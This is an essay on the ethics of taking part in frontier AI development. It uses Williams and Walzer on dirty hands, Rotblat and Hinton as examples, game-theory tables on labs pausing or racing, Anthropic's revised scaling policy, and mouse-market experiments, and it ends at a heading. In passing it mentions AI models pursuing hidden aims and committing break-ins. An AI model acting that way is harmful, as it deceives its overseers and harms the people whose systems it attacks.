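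Many AI staff also want the technology to exist. George would rather the weapons research didn't happen at all, whereas plenty of engineers at frontier labs are excited by their work and expect it to cure diseases. Taking the job doesn't go against their convictions, so Williams's point about integrity doesn't apply to them. Critics have to object instead to what these engineers do to other people. Williams's point does apply to someone like Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic even though he doesn't think the benefits justify the risk, but he can reply that his own work is meant to reduce the danger.

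In other respects, George has a weaker case for taking the job than an AI engineer does. The weapons he would work on are meant to kill people, and most AI models are not. But he needs the money for his children, while an engineer good enough for a frontier lab can usually earn a decent living elsewhere.

George also knows who will replace him and what that man will do. Williams deliberately builds this certainty into his examples, and he accepts that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be. But he calls it "a cop-out" to escape every hard choice by insisting that the good result might not happen. A lab's leaders, however, have real grounds to doubt that their taking part lowers the risk, because nobody has yet shown that it does.

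Williams admits that his examples leave out how people got into their situations. Jim stumbled on the soldiers during a botanical expedition. The founders of the frontier labs helped start the race they now cite as their reason for taking part, so they bear more responsibility than Jim does, even if they now face an equally hard choice.

### Is it self-indulgent to want clean hands?

In a 2026 forum discussion, one commenter criticised alignment researchers who refuse any work funded by the US Department of War. The commenter argued that the department would build its AI anyway, with whoever was still willing to help, and that its models would be less well aligned. On this view, researchers who refuse bring about the result they fear for the sake of feeling clean. The commenter thought they should ask only whether their research would make a catastrophe less likely.

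Part of this is a factual claim, and the commenter weakens it by adding that the department has the money and a strong incentive to solve alignment, since it can't use models that pursue hidden aims. If so, the department might manage fairly well without the refusers. The claim that the refusers "bring about" the bad result relies on negative responsibility again, and it leaves out the fact that the department makes its own decisions.

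The accusation of self-indulgence is about motives, and Williams takes it seriously. He thinks people deserve it when they care less about others than about their picture of themselves as caring. A man may do something foolish because he loves Isolde, or because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan. People can likewise act generously or loyally because they like to think of themselves as generous or loyal.

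Utilitarians can be morally self-indulgent too. Williams imagines a man who abandons someone who depends on him for the sake of the general welfare, but mainly because he likes to see himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A founder who builds dangerous AI because he thinks only he can be trusted to do it carefully might be indulging himself in the same way. Coxon called Anthropic's gamble "hubristic", which is close to this accusation.

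People who refuse often say that if evil must come, it will not come through them. Williams argues that this thought, which he shortens to "not through me", isn't a motive. It shows that someone is knowingly refusing, but we still have to ask why. She may be afraid of being contaminated, which can be a kind of cowardice. She may be too proud to give in to other people's threats. Or she may be horrified by what the work could do to people, in which case she is rightly concerned with them and the accusation of self-indulgence is false.

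Outsiders can rarely tell which motive a person is acting on, but Williams gives some weight to whether the person sacrifices anything. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, though not his OpenAI ones, by leaving when he did. That is some evidence that he wasn't merely enjoying his own virtue, but not that he was right, since people often make sacrifices for bad ideas.

### Walzer on doing wrong for good reasons

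Someone who takes part may also have done something wrong even if taking part was the best choice. In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) describes a politician who has always condemned torture and wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the colonial capital, set to go off within a day, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician orders his men to torture the prisoner. Walzer thinks this may be exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms, but that the politician is still guilty of a moral crime and so has what Walzer calls dirty hands.

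It sounds contradictory to say that a person did wrong by doing what he should. Walzer answers that people who break a moral rule for a good reason still behave as if the rule applies. They offer a justification, which denies fault, and often add an excuse, which admits it. Hamlet does both when he tells his mother "I must be cruel only to be kind", claiming to do good while admitting that he is being cruel.

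Utilitarians can explain the politician's guilt without admitting that he did anything wrong. They say the feeling is useful because people who feel guilty about breaking good rules will break them less often. Walzer points out that a politician who believed this explanation would have no reason to feel guilty, so the useful feeling would probably disappear. The explanation also implies that innocent people should suffer for having acted well, which is a strange thing for a utilitarian to encourage.

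If Walzer is right, someone could agree with the reply that a lab that lowers the total risk should keep going, and also agree with much of the objection, because the lab still wrongs the people it endangers without their consent. But this applies only if the lab is right that it lowers the total risk. If it raises the risk, its leaders have made things worse, and feeling guilty about it doesn't make theirs a case of dirty hands in a good cause.

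Walzer's politician also differs from a lab's founders because voters chose him and expect him to protect them, while nobody elected the founders to act for humanity. Walzer suggests that politicians may have no right to keep their hands clean, but that the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. An engineer with a job offer can claim this right, but founders gave it up voluntarily. According to the reply, the engineer should take part if the outcome would be better, but Walzer gives her a reason to decline even then.

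### What a lab or an employee would owe

Walzer thinks guilt should come with a penalty. He is suspicious of the "suffering servant", a leader who does terrible things with a heavy heart, because such a leader decides for himself how much to suffer. He prefers the Russian terrorists in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill and then accept execution. He doesn't want politicians executed, but he does want them to face a definite penalty that fits the wrong, as when people who break an unjust law openly accept their punishment. He regrets that nobody is in a position to impose such a penalty. He also mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a "duty to make reparations".

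The easiest part of such a debt for a lab to meet is telling people plainly that it is exposing them to a risk they never agreed to, and how large it thinks the risk is. Hubinger did some of this when he published his own estimate. But a chief executive who tells interviewers how badly he sleeps is a suffering servant who has chosen his own penalty, and lost sleep is a light one. Candour is harder for a lab when it gives regulators or customers a reason to say no.

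Compensation is harder, because if the worst happens, nobody will be left to pay or receive it. A lab would have to pay people for the risk in advance. Even at $1,000 each for a 5% risk of death, which is absurdly little, compensating eight billion people would take $8 trillion, more than any lab could pay. A lab could at least pay in full for smaller harms, such as break-ins by its models, and support laws that make it liable for them. It could also share its profits much more widely than companies normally do. An employee who believes she is taking part in a necessary wrong should feel awkward about getting rich from it, and could give much of the money to independent safety research.

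If a lab's only justification for building dangerous AI is that its rivals would build it more carelessly, it should be ready to stop once that is no longer true. An employee who relies on this justification should know which facts would make her leave, and should keep checking whether they have changed. Although this is easy to promise, very few people have done it when it mattered.

### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

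According to a description of an interview with him in the online archive Digital Commonwealth, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left his wife and family in Poland before Germany invaded, and in 1944 he followed his mentor, James Chadwick, to the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb. By his own account, reproduced in Miller (2005), Rotblat had persuaded himself that the only way to stop Germany using a bomb was for the Allies to have one and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that they would use it, even against the Germans.

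Rotblat began to doubt this justification long before he left. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls "a disagreeable shock" in March 1944, and he came to realise that stopping Hitler might not be the project's real aim. He carried on, and *Joseph Rotblat* quotes his explanation that he was very unhappy about the work but couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he resigned and left before Christmas.

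In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. The war with Japan was still going on and may have given some of the others another reason to stay, so they may not all have lacked a conscience. But Rotblat's example shows how easily people can continue with a project after their original reason for joining has gone.

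American authorities nearly stopped Rotblat from leaving. *Rotblat (2009)*, a post on a blog about the history of his later campaigning, describes a thick dossier that accused him of being a spy. His belongings disappeared on the train journey home. The authorities forbade him to tell his fellow scientists why he was leaving, and he first explained his reasons publicly some forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

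In consequentialist terms, Rotblat's departure achieved nothing, since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August. But he wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they couldn't follow his example, and his case is a poor test of what resignations can do. Coxon was able to explain the decision publicly. OpenAI's old agreements against criticising the company would have put departing employees in a position closer to Rotblat's.

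Rotblat did not behave as if leaving had made his hands clean, either. He called the project a traumatic experience and spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. This looks very much like the kind of atonement Walzer had in mind.

AI staff will find it harder than Rotblat did to know when their reason for doing the work no longer applies. He feared one enemy, and he could learn that it had given up on the bomb. For AI staff, "someone less careful" can always be a different rival, as when OpenAI's founders worried about Google and Amodei now worries about authoritarian states. If an engineer joined to keep one particular company from leading and that company falls behind, she should ask whether she is staying for a new reason that would have persuaded her to join.

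### Hinton and the "normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 and warned the public about the technology. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't (Fortune, 2023). He said that part of him now regretted his life's work (The Week, *Geoffrey Hinton*).

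His use of the argument is unusually honest, because he calls it an excuse and says he uses it to console himself. Walzer discusses firing squads that give a few members blanks, so that nobody knows whether he fired a fatal shot. He has no objection when the execution is justified and the men merely feel bad. But if one of them believes the prisoner is innocent and the trick still comforts him, Walzer doubts that he takes that belief seriously. An engineer who thinks her work may kill everyone, but feels better because another applicant would have done it, should worry that she doesn't take her belief seriously either.

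Hinton has a better defence. In a 2025 conference interview, published in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he distinguished guilty regret, which people feel when they knew at the time that they were doing wrong, from regret in hindsight. He said he felt no guilty regret, because he had expected AI to be mainly good and hadn't been very aware of the risks, and that with the same knowledge he would do the same again. If this is accurate, he doesn't have dirty hands in Walzer's sense, because he never knowingly broke a moral rule for the sake of a greater good. Altman can't use this defence, because he was calling the technology a threat to humanity's existence before he helped to found OpenAI.

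In the same interview Hinton repeated that others would have done his work, and guessed that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later. That guess is probably too low. He also said that perhaps a hundred people were working on such ideas twenty or forty years ago. If a hundred equally productive people work on something for twenty years, removing one of them delays it by about ten weeks, and Hinton contributed more than most of them. Later researchers might have made up some of the lost time, but ten weeks is longer than the typical lead of a frontier model today.

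He has since become gloomier but no more apologetic. He told the BBC that it made him very sad to have put his life into something so dangerous while people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough. But The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* reports that he still doesn't regret his part, because AI "would have been developed without me". He told the Guardian that he didn't trust Altman at all, as 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reported on 4 November. He also told the Guardian that humanity might have been "better off never developing it", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

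These statements are consistent, because something can be a disaster for the world even though no single contributor made much difference to it. Still, Hinton does seem to think that he owes something. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports that he says in a new documentary that he has a duty to warn people and must make full use of his reputation to do it. Similarly, a careful driver who hits a child through no fault of his own may feel that he must do something for the family, and we would think less of him if he didn't.

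### Regret in Claude's constitution

Anthropic comes closer than most companies to admitting that it has dirty hands. In Claude's constitution, it defends its strategy as a bet but grants that a wiser civilization would probably be developing AI more cautiously. On a generous reading, this has the same form as Hamlet's line, with the bet as the justification and the remark about civilization as an admission that something is wrong with what Anthropic is doing, even if it is the best option available.

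A sceptic will notice that the sentence criticizes civilization rather than Anthropic. Walzer contrasts his guilty politician with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who thinks killing in a just war is terribly sad but not wrong. Anthropic's regret could easily be like the soldier's. A company can be sorry that the world is badly coordinated without believing it has wronged anybody, and Anthropic is also one of the competitors that make coordination difficult. Carlsmith went further, writing that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

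A company can also express regret without giving up much, and doing so may even help its business if readers conclude that such a thoughtful company must be safe. Walzer would want to know what Anthropic is sacrificing. Its support for a law that could block its own models might be a large sacrifice, and so might its promise to admit outside evaluators. But it also dropped its pledge to halt, which was the closest thing it had to a penalty fixed in advance.

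Amodei's position makes the generous reading harder to defend. A person with dirty hands wishes he didn't have to do what he is doing, and would stop if the emergency ended. Amodei considers stopping undesirable as well as infeasible. He may regret the speed of the race and the pressure to make money, but he doesn't seem to think building the technology is a wrong his rivals have forced on him.

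## What changes when every lab reasons the same way

Each AI lab could be right to keep going while the others do, and together they could still produce a far more dangerous race than any of them wants. Their position may be like that of a concert audience. When the front rows stand up, the people behind them have to stand too if they want to see the stage. Soon the whole hall is standing, and everyone is less comfortable with no better view than before. Most of them had a good reason to get up, and most would gladly sit down if the others did.

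### Two labs deciding whether to pause

Suppose there are only two labs, a careful one and a careless one, and each can pause or race. The table gives illustrative figures for the total risk of catastrophe in each case.

| | Careless lab pauses | Careless lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful lab pauses** | 5% | 30% |
| **Careful lab races** | 15% | 25% |

If the careless lab races, the careful lab should race too, because its chance of winning lowers the risk from 30% to 25%. If the careless lab pauses, the careful lab should pause too, because racing alone would raise the risk from 5% to 15%. So the careful lab has to guess what the other lab will do. On these figures, it should race if it thinks the other lab is more than two-thirds likely to race.

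The careless lab doesn't have this excuse, though hardly any lab thinks of itself as the careless one. If the careless lab accepted the figures and wanted only to lower the risk, it would pause whatever the careful lab did. Pausing would cut the risk from 25% to 15% if the careful lab kept working, and from 30% to 5% if the careful lab paused too.

If both labs see themselves as the careful one, each will pause if it is confident enough that the other will too, and race otherwise. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If both race, each will sincerely say that stopping alone would make things worse, though at most one of them can be right.

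Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Labs would be in this position if they wanted something from the race besides safety. Suppose the money and prestige a lab gets from racing are worth as much to it as avoiding 12 percentage points of risk. The next table subtracts those 12 points whenever the lab races and compares the result with two other situations.

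| The lab's situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It wants only to lower the risk | pause (5 against 15) | race (25 against 30) |
| Racing is also worth 12 points to it | race (3 against 5) | race (13 against 30) |
| Its rival will never stop | cannot happen | race (25 against 30) |

In the middle row, a promise from the rival to pause doesn't help, because the lab would take advantage of it by racing. Both labs would still prefer a joint pause (5) to a joint race (13), so they need a law or some other penalty to hold them to the pause. If racing were worth more than 20 points to a lab, it would prefer even a joint race to a joint pause, and could no longer blame its rivals for its decision to race.

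If the rival will never stop by choice, only someone with power over it can bring about a joint pause. But the other labs may be far enough ahead to pause without it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Even if no Chinese lab would ever stop, the American labs could agree to spend some of those months on testing and security. A rival that won't stop therefore limits how long the others can safely pause, but it rules out a pause only if it is close behind them.

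### What if everyone acted on the same reason?

So far the careful lab has tried to predict its rival's behaviour. Under several moral theories, it should think about everyone who reasons as it does.

Immanuel Kant thought that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to act on. If every lab that considers itself careful acts on the principle "I will build dangerous AI because someone less careful would otherwise do it", the result is the race they all say they want to avoid. A lab can reply that its real principle is to race while others race and pause when they pause, and that it would be happy for everyone to adopt this. But two labs could follow this principle perfectly and race forever, each waiting for the other to stop. A better principle would also include trying to get everyone to stop.

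Rule consequentialists think an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. "Race if you believe you are the most careful" is a bad rule, because nearly every founder believes they are the most careful, and when both labs follow it the risk is 25%. If the rule is never to race, and there is a one in four chance that the careless lab ignores it, the risk averages about 11%. The usual objection is that following a good rule can do harm when others break it. If the careless lab is already racing, a careful lab that pauses to follow the rule raises the risk from 25% to 30%. A rule consequentialist can add an exception for when there is strong evidence that others won't comply, but it has to be narrow, or every lab will claim it.

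The strangest of these arguments comes from decision theory. If you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, you can't influence the copy, but if you decide to pause, it will too, because it reasons the same way. Some decision theorists conclude that you should choose as if for both of you. On that view, the only possible results in the two-lab table are 5% and 25%, so you should pause.

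Many lab leaders have worked together, read the same essays and used the same argument for racing, so one lab's decision may be some evidence of what another will decide, even though the labs aren't copies of each other. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the careless lab will race. If the careful lab's choice is unrelated to the careless lab's, the risk is 23% if the careful lab races and 25% if it pauses, so the careful lab should race. But if the careless lab has less than a 72% chance of racing in cases where the careful lab pauses, pausing is better. The same calculation applies if the pause makes the careless lab less likely to race by impressing its staff, which requires no unusual decision theory.

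In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith doesn't think this argument shows that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He notes that some developers, and some who might join them, profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would keep going whatever others did. Because they don't reason as Anthropic does, Anthropic's decision to stop would not be evidence that they would stop too. He says Anthropic could instead follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had better values, but he finds this less natural.

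Carlsmith is right about developers like that, but his reply doesn't cover those whose leaders do reason like Anthropic's. For them, the argument still supports slowing down together for as long as their lead over the others allows. Carlsmith might not object, since he thinks Anthropic should be ready to join the right kind of effort to stop anyone building superintelligence until people understand it far better. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and devote itself to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely, though he wishes he were more confident that it would.

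### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment applied regardless of what its rivals did and lasted more than two years, until Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

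Anthropic's main justification was that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, which GovAI calls a collective action problem. In a policy passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A careful lab reasons this way when it expects its rival to race. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

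Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, had wanted the change for about a year. Speaking for himself, he argued that the old commitment had been a mistake and was already doing harm. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to need protection from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to have that protection ready in time without something like a pause, possibly one lasting years.

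As a result, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models had not reached those levels. A doctor who had to close her clinic whenever she diagnosed a certain disease would be under similar pressure not to find it. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he expected the company to be more honest about risks if an alarming conclusion didn't automatically shut it down.

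He also described a large "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused alone in this zone would look deluded, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He added that the leader in a race is often the most credible one to offer a draw.

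Karnofsky went further than the official justification. He doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, and he strongly denies that it currently resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity. That would put at least one of Anthropic's rivals in the bottom row of the second table. He agrees with Anthropic that it shouldn't promise to stop alone, but their reasons imply different remedies. Labs can solve a coordination problem by agreeing to act together, but a company that would refuse any agreement has to be forced to stop.

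Outsiders can't check Karnofsky's claim, because he chose not to name the companies. He also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, though he had said that the situation could change. Labs do sometimes slow down without an agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, and Anthropic later delayed a model. But these delays lasted weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face frightened the labs more than any written policy had.

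Some critics felt misled. One on LessWrong quoted an earlier description of commitments like Anthropic's that said "if needed, we will delay", and thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. But he points out that METR, which developed the idea of these policies with him, had suggested an escape clause from the start. A developer could continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

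The escape clause allowed a lab to use the replaceability argument, but required a public campaign and an embarrassing admission in return. Version 3.0 is milder. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to write down how its risks compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Karnofsky thinks pausing unilaterally could still be right in some circumstances, which he has listed in a private document. The list may help Anthropic, but it doesn't reassure a rival like OpenAI, which can't prepare to match a pause without knowing what would trigger one.

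His arguments are also stronger against a pause of several years than against a short pause meant to persuade another lab to join. Suppose both labs are racing, with a risk of 25%. The careful lab stops for a few weeks and asks the other to do the same. If the other lab agrees, the risk falls to 5%. If it refuses, the careful lab starts again, but has lost enough ground to raise the risk to 26%. Trying the pause lowers the overall risk if the chance that the other lab agrees is more than about 5%. If a failed attempt would raise the risk to 28%, that chance has to be more than about 13%.

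### From the July letter to December

In late July 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 frontier lab employees had signed it a day after it appeared, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. He called it the most important open letter in years.

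The signatories wanted government support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Such tools could let labs check whether the others have stopped, which would make each lab more likely to stop. Some signatories went further and called for a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down", Axios reported.

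Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. The first step in his plan was the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while guarding against secret cheating. He said that pacing doesn't mean halting. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one method he suggested, a system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

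Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to train fewer or weaker models could look like that. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from working together on safety even when this would clearly do good. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, wrote that antitrust law might prevent it. So labs have some grounds for saying they can't simply agree to stop, but they can ask governments for an exemption, as Amodei did.

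Other leaders replied warmly but committed to much less. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and made the same promise on evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* reports that Hassabis had earlier said a slightly slower pace might be better for society, and that Amodei had said he would prefer a slowdown if it could be enforced across competitors. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases wouldn't address Amodei's main fear, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

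Governments were less supportive. Alberto writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. But the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, and American labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House that, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

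At the end of November, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no incident had prompted the training delay, which had helped Anthropic move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

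The six-week delay is a real sacrifice because a leading model typically stays in front for only about seven weeks. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and its new outside shareholders may dislike delays. The 14-day wait is much less impressive. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the only sensible thing to do is stop the car, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

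Häggström supposes, optimistically, that once AI starts improving itself it will need six more generations to reach the dangerous levels. Six of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which over six generations would add up to between 12 and 18 months. That is close to the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk, though the real delay would be shorter if other work on new models continued during the waits. By Amodei's own standard, the law he proposes might provide enough time, but Anthropic's voluntary wait wouldn't.

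Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This doesn't prove that Hassabis's support was empty, since a company can release models quickly and still train their successors slowly. But it wouldn't reassure another lab wondering whether Google would join a pause. By early December, the leaders' September statements had led to outside evaluators at two companies but no agreement to slow down. It is too soon after Anthropic's announcement to tell whether rivals will match its new measures.

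### What a lab owes if it races only because others do

A lab that says it races only because others do should, by its own reasoning, prefer that everybody stop, and it should work toward that for the same reason it races. In the two-lab table, the careful lab lowers the risk by 5 points when it races against a careless rival, whereas a joint pause would lower it by 20. If the lab's efforts made a joint pause 25 percentage points more likely, they would do as much good as its racing does. Even one percentage point would lower the risk by 0.2 points, which would save 16 million lives in expectation. It would be odd for such a lab to spend billions of dollars on racing and almost nothing on trying to bring about a pause.

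Carlsmith, who sees no other viable justification for building superintelligence, accepts much of this and hopes to help bring about restraint. Amodei has other reasons to keep building, so he needn't work for a complete halt. But he thinks everyone should go more slowly, which commits him to working for a joint slowdown.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to bring about a joint halt when tests find dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions. They could hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. A law could also require them to test their models and to pause if the tests found dangerous capabilities. A lab whose rival would never agree should concentrate on the law, and a lab whose rivals mainly need reassurance could start with the other three.

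It would certainly matter if a lab published the terms on which it would stop. The lab would have to specify which other companies must stop too, at what level of capability, for how long, and what evidence of their compliance it would accept. Karnofsky is wary of tying promises to rivals' behaviour, since labs know little about each other's safeguards and could commit themselves to a pause that harms them and helps nobody. Evaluators with full access to every lab would make such a pause less likely, so it matters that labs have given evaluators less access than promised.

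The checks needn't be perfect. Suppose the careful lab can either race its rival, with a 25% risk, or agree with it to pause. The risk under the agreement is 5% if the rival complies and 30% if it secretly cheats. The agreement is then safer than racing as long as the chance of cheating is below 80%.

Campaigning for a law also counts if the law would stop the lab's own models. Amodei's proposals count because he wants regulators to be able to block training, release or internal use when the risk is unacceptable. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such rules let the leading labs write the law and shut out competitors, Freedom Bunker reports. The suspicion is reasonable, and the best evidence against it would be a lab that still supported the law when the law was about to delay its next model. A law also has an advantage over a private deal, which would let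 the companies decide when to start again. Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

A lab can make an offer without waiting for Congress. Anthropic could announce that it will extend its 14-day wait to 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google do the same. If they refused, Anthropic would lose nothing, and everyone would know who had refused. A forum commenter suggested, more radically, that Anthropic sell the right to sue it if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years. The proposed price of $100 billion makes that plan hardly practical, but a lab that wants to be believed could use ordinary contracts to make its promises expensive to break.

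General warnings about the danger and praise for coordination without specific terms count for much less than a lab's commitment to stop if its rivals do. Rivals can agree with such statements completely and still not know whether the lab would stop if they did.

Employees who say that someone else would do their job have a similar duty, though a smaller one because they have less power. Signing the July letter was a start, but they risked little by signing once their employers had endorsed it. Capabilities researchers could go further and publicly promise to stop work if enough of their counterparts at rival labs made the same promise. Nobody would have to stop first, and a company would find it very hard to replace them all at once.

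## Experiments on the excuse that someone else would do it

Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether people do more harm when refusing might not prevent it. The experiments involved small sums of money and actual harm.

### A mouse or ten euros

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had people choose between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. Some decided alone, and others traded in markets. In one market, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and if they made a deal, the mouse died. In another, seven buyers and nine sellers could trade with each other.

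Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports an experiment in which about 46% of people who decided alone took €10 and let a mouse die. In markets, 72% of sellers trading with one buyer and 76% of sellers in a larger group accepted a deal to let the mouse die for €10 or less. When the choice had no moral side, people behaved much the same whether they traded or decided alone.

In the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk connected the result to the saying "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." But that saying can't explain most of the increase. In the two-person market, a seller who refused saved the mouse, because nobody else could sell it. Even so, the share who accepted rose from 46% to 72% in that market, and it rose only four more points in the larger market, where another seller could step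 in. The price also fell sharply in the larger market, but nine sellers facing seven buyers would probably undercut each other whatever they were selling.

Other economists later repeated the experiment and got the same main result, but explained it differently. Falk and Szech's traders had several chances to make a deal, while the people who decided alone chose only once. When both groups chose repeatedly, the difference disappeared. The study is therefore weak evidence about markets, and even weaker evidence about the excuse that someone else would do it.

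In a better test, presented at the University of Bologna, Giorgia Romagnoli and her co-authors compared two kinds of market. In the first, a trader could prevent a trade by refusing it, while in the second, other traders could make it instead. Moral restraint broke down completely in the second kind, mainly because people reasoned that others would trade if they didn't. Market experience also led participants to underestimate how moral other people were.

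### When one refusal may not be enough

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) removed the bargaining and varied only whether one person's choice decided the result. Its 252 participants, mostly students, watched a video of mice being gassed. Then 124 of them decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years.

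The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person chose it, all eight mice died. A participant could therefore save the mice only if the other seven also refused. In these groups 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of those who decided alone. If the groups had made no difference, a gap that large would appear about one time in 25.

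The mice died in all 16 groups, mainly because they were spared only if all eight people in a group refused. If people in groups had refused as often as people deciding alone, all eight would still have refused less than 1% of the time. The change in behaviour therefore made little difference to the number of deaths.

In a later repeat of the experiment, people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, the charity received €120 if all eight people gave up their €10, and otherwise nothing. Another 240 people made the same choice one after another, knowing what those before them had done. The table shows how many people took the money.

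| Choice | Alone | Eight people at once | Eight people in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, second round | about 40% | 70.8% | 86.3% |

People who decided alone chose much as they had the first time when they repeated the choice. In the groups, more people took the money the second time, after learning that someone had already destroyed the first donation.

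The people who chose in turn give the clearest evidence about replacement. In the first round, 87 of them chose while the donation for the children could still be saved, and 28 (32%) took the €10. The other 153 knew that somebody had already destroyed the donation, and 145 (95%) took the money.

In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of participants who thought their choice had no chance of mattering still turned the money down. They behaved as the objection's second premise requires, although some may have misunderstood the rules.

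#### Excuse or honest reasoning?

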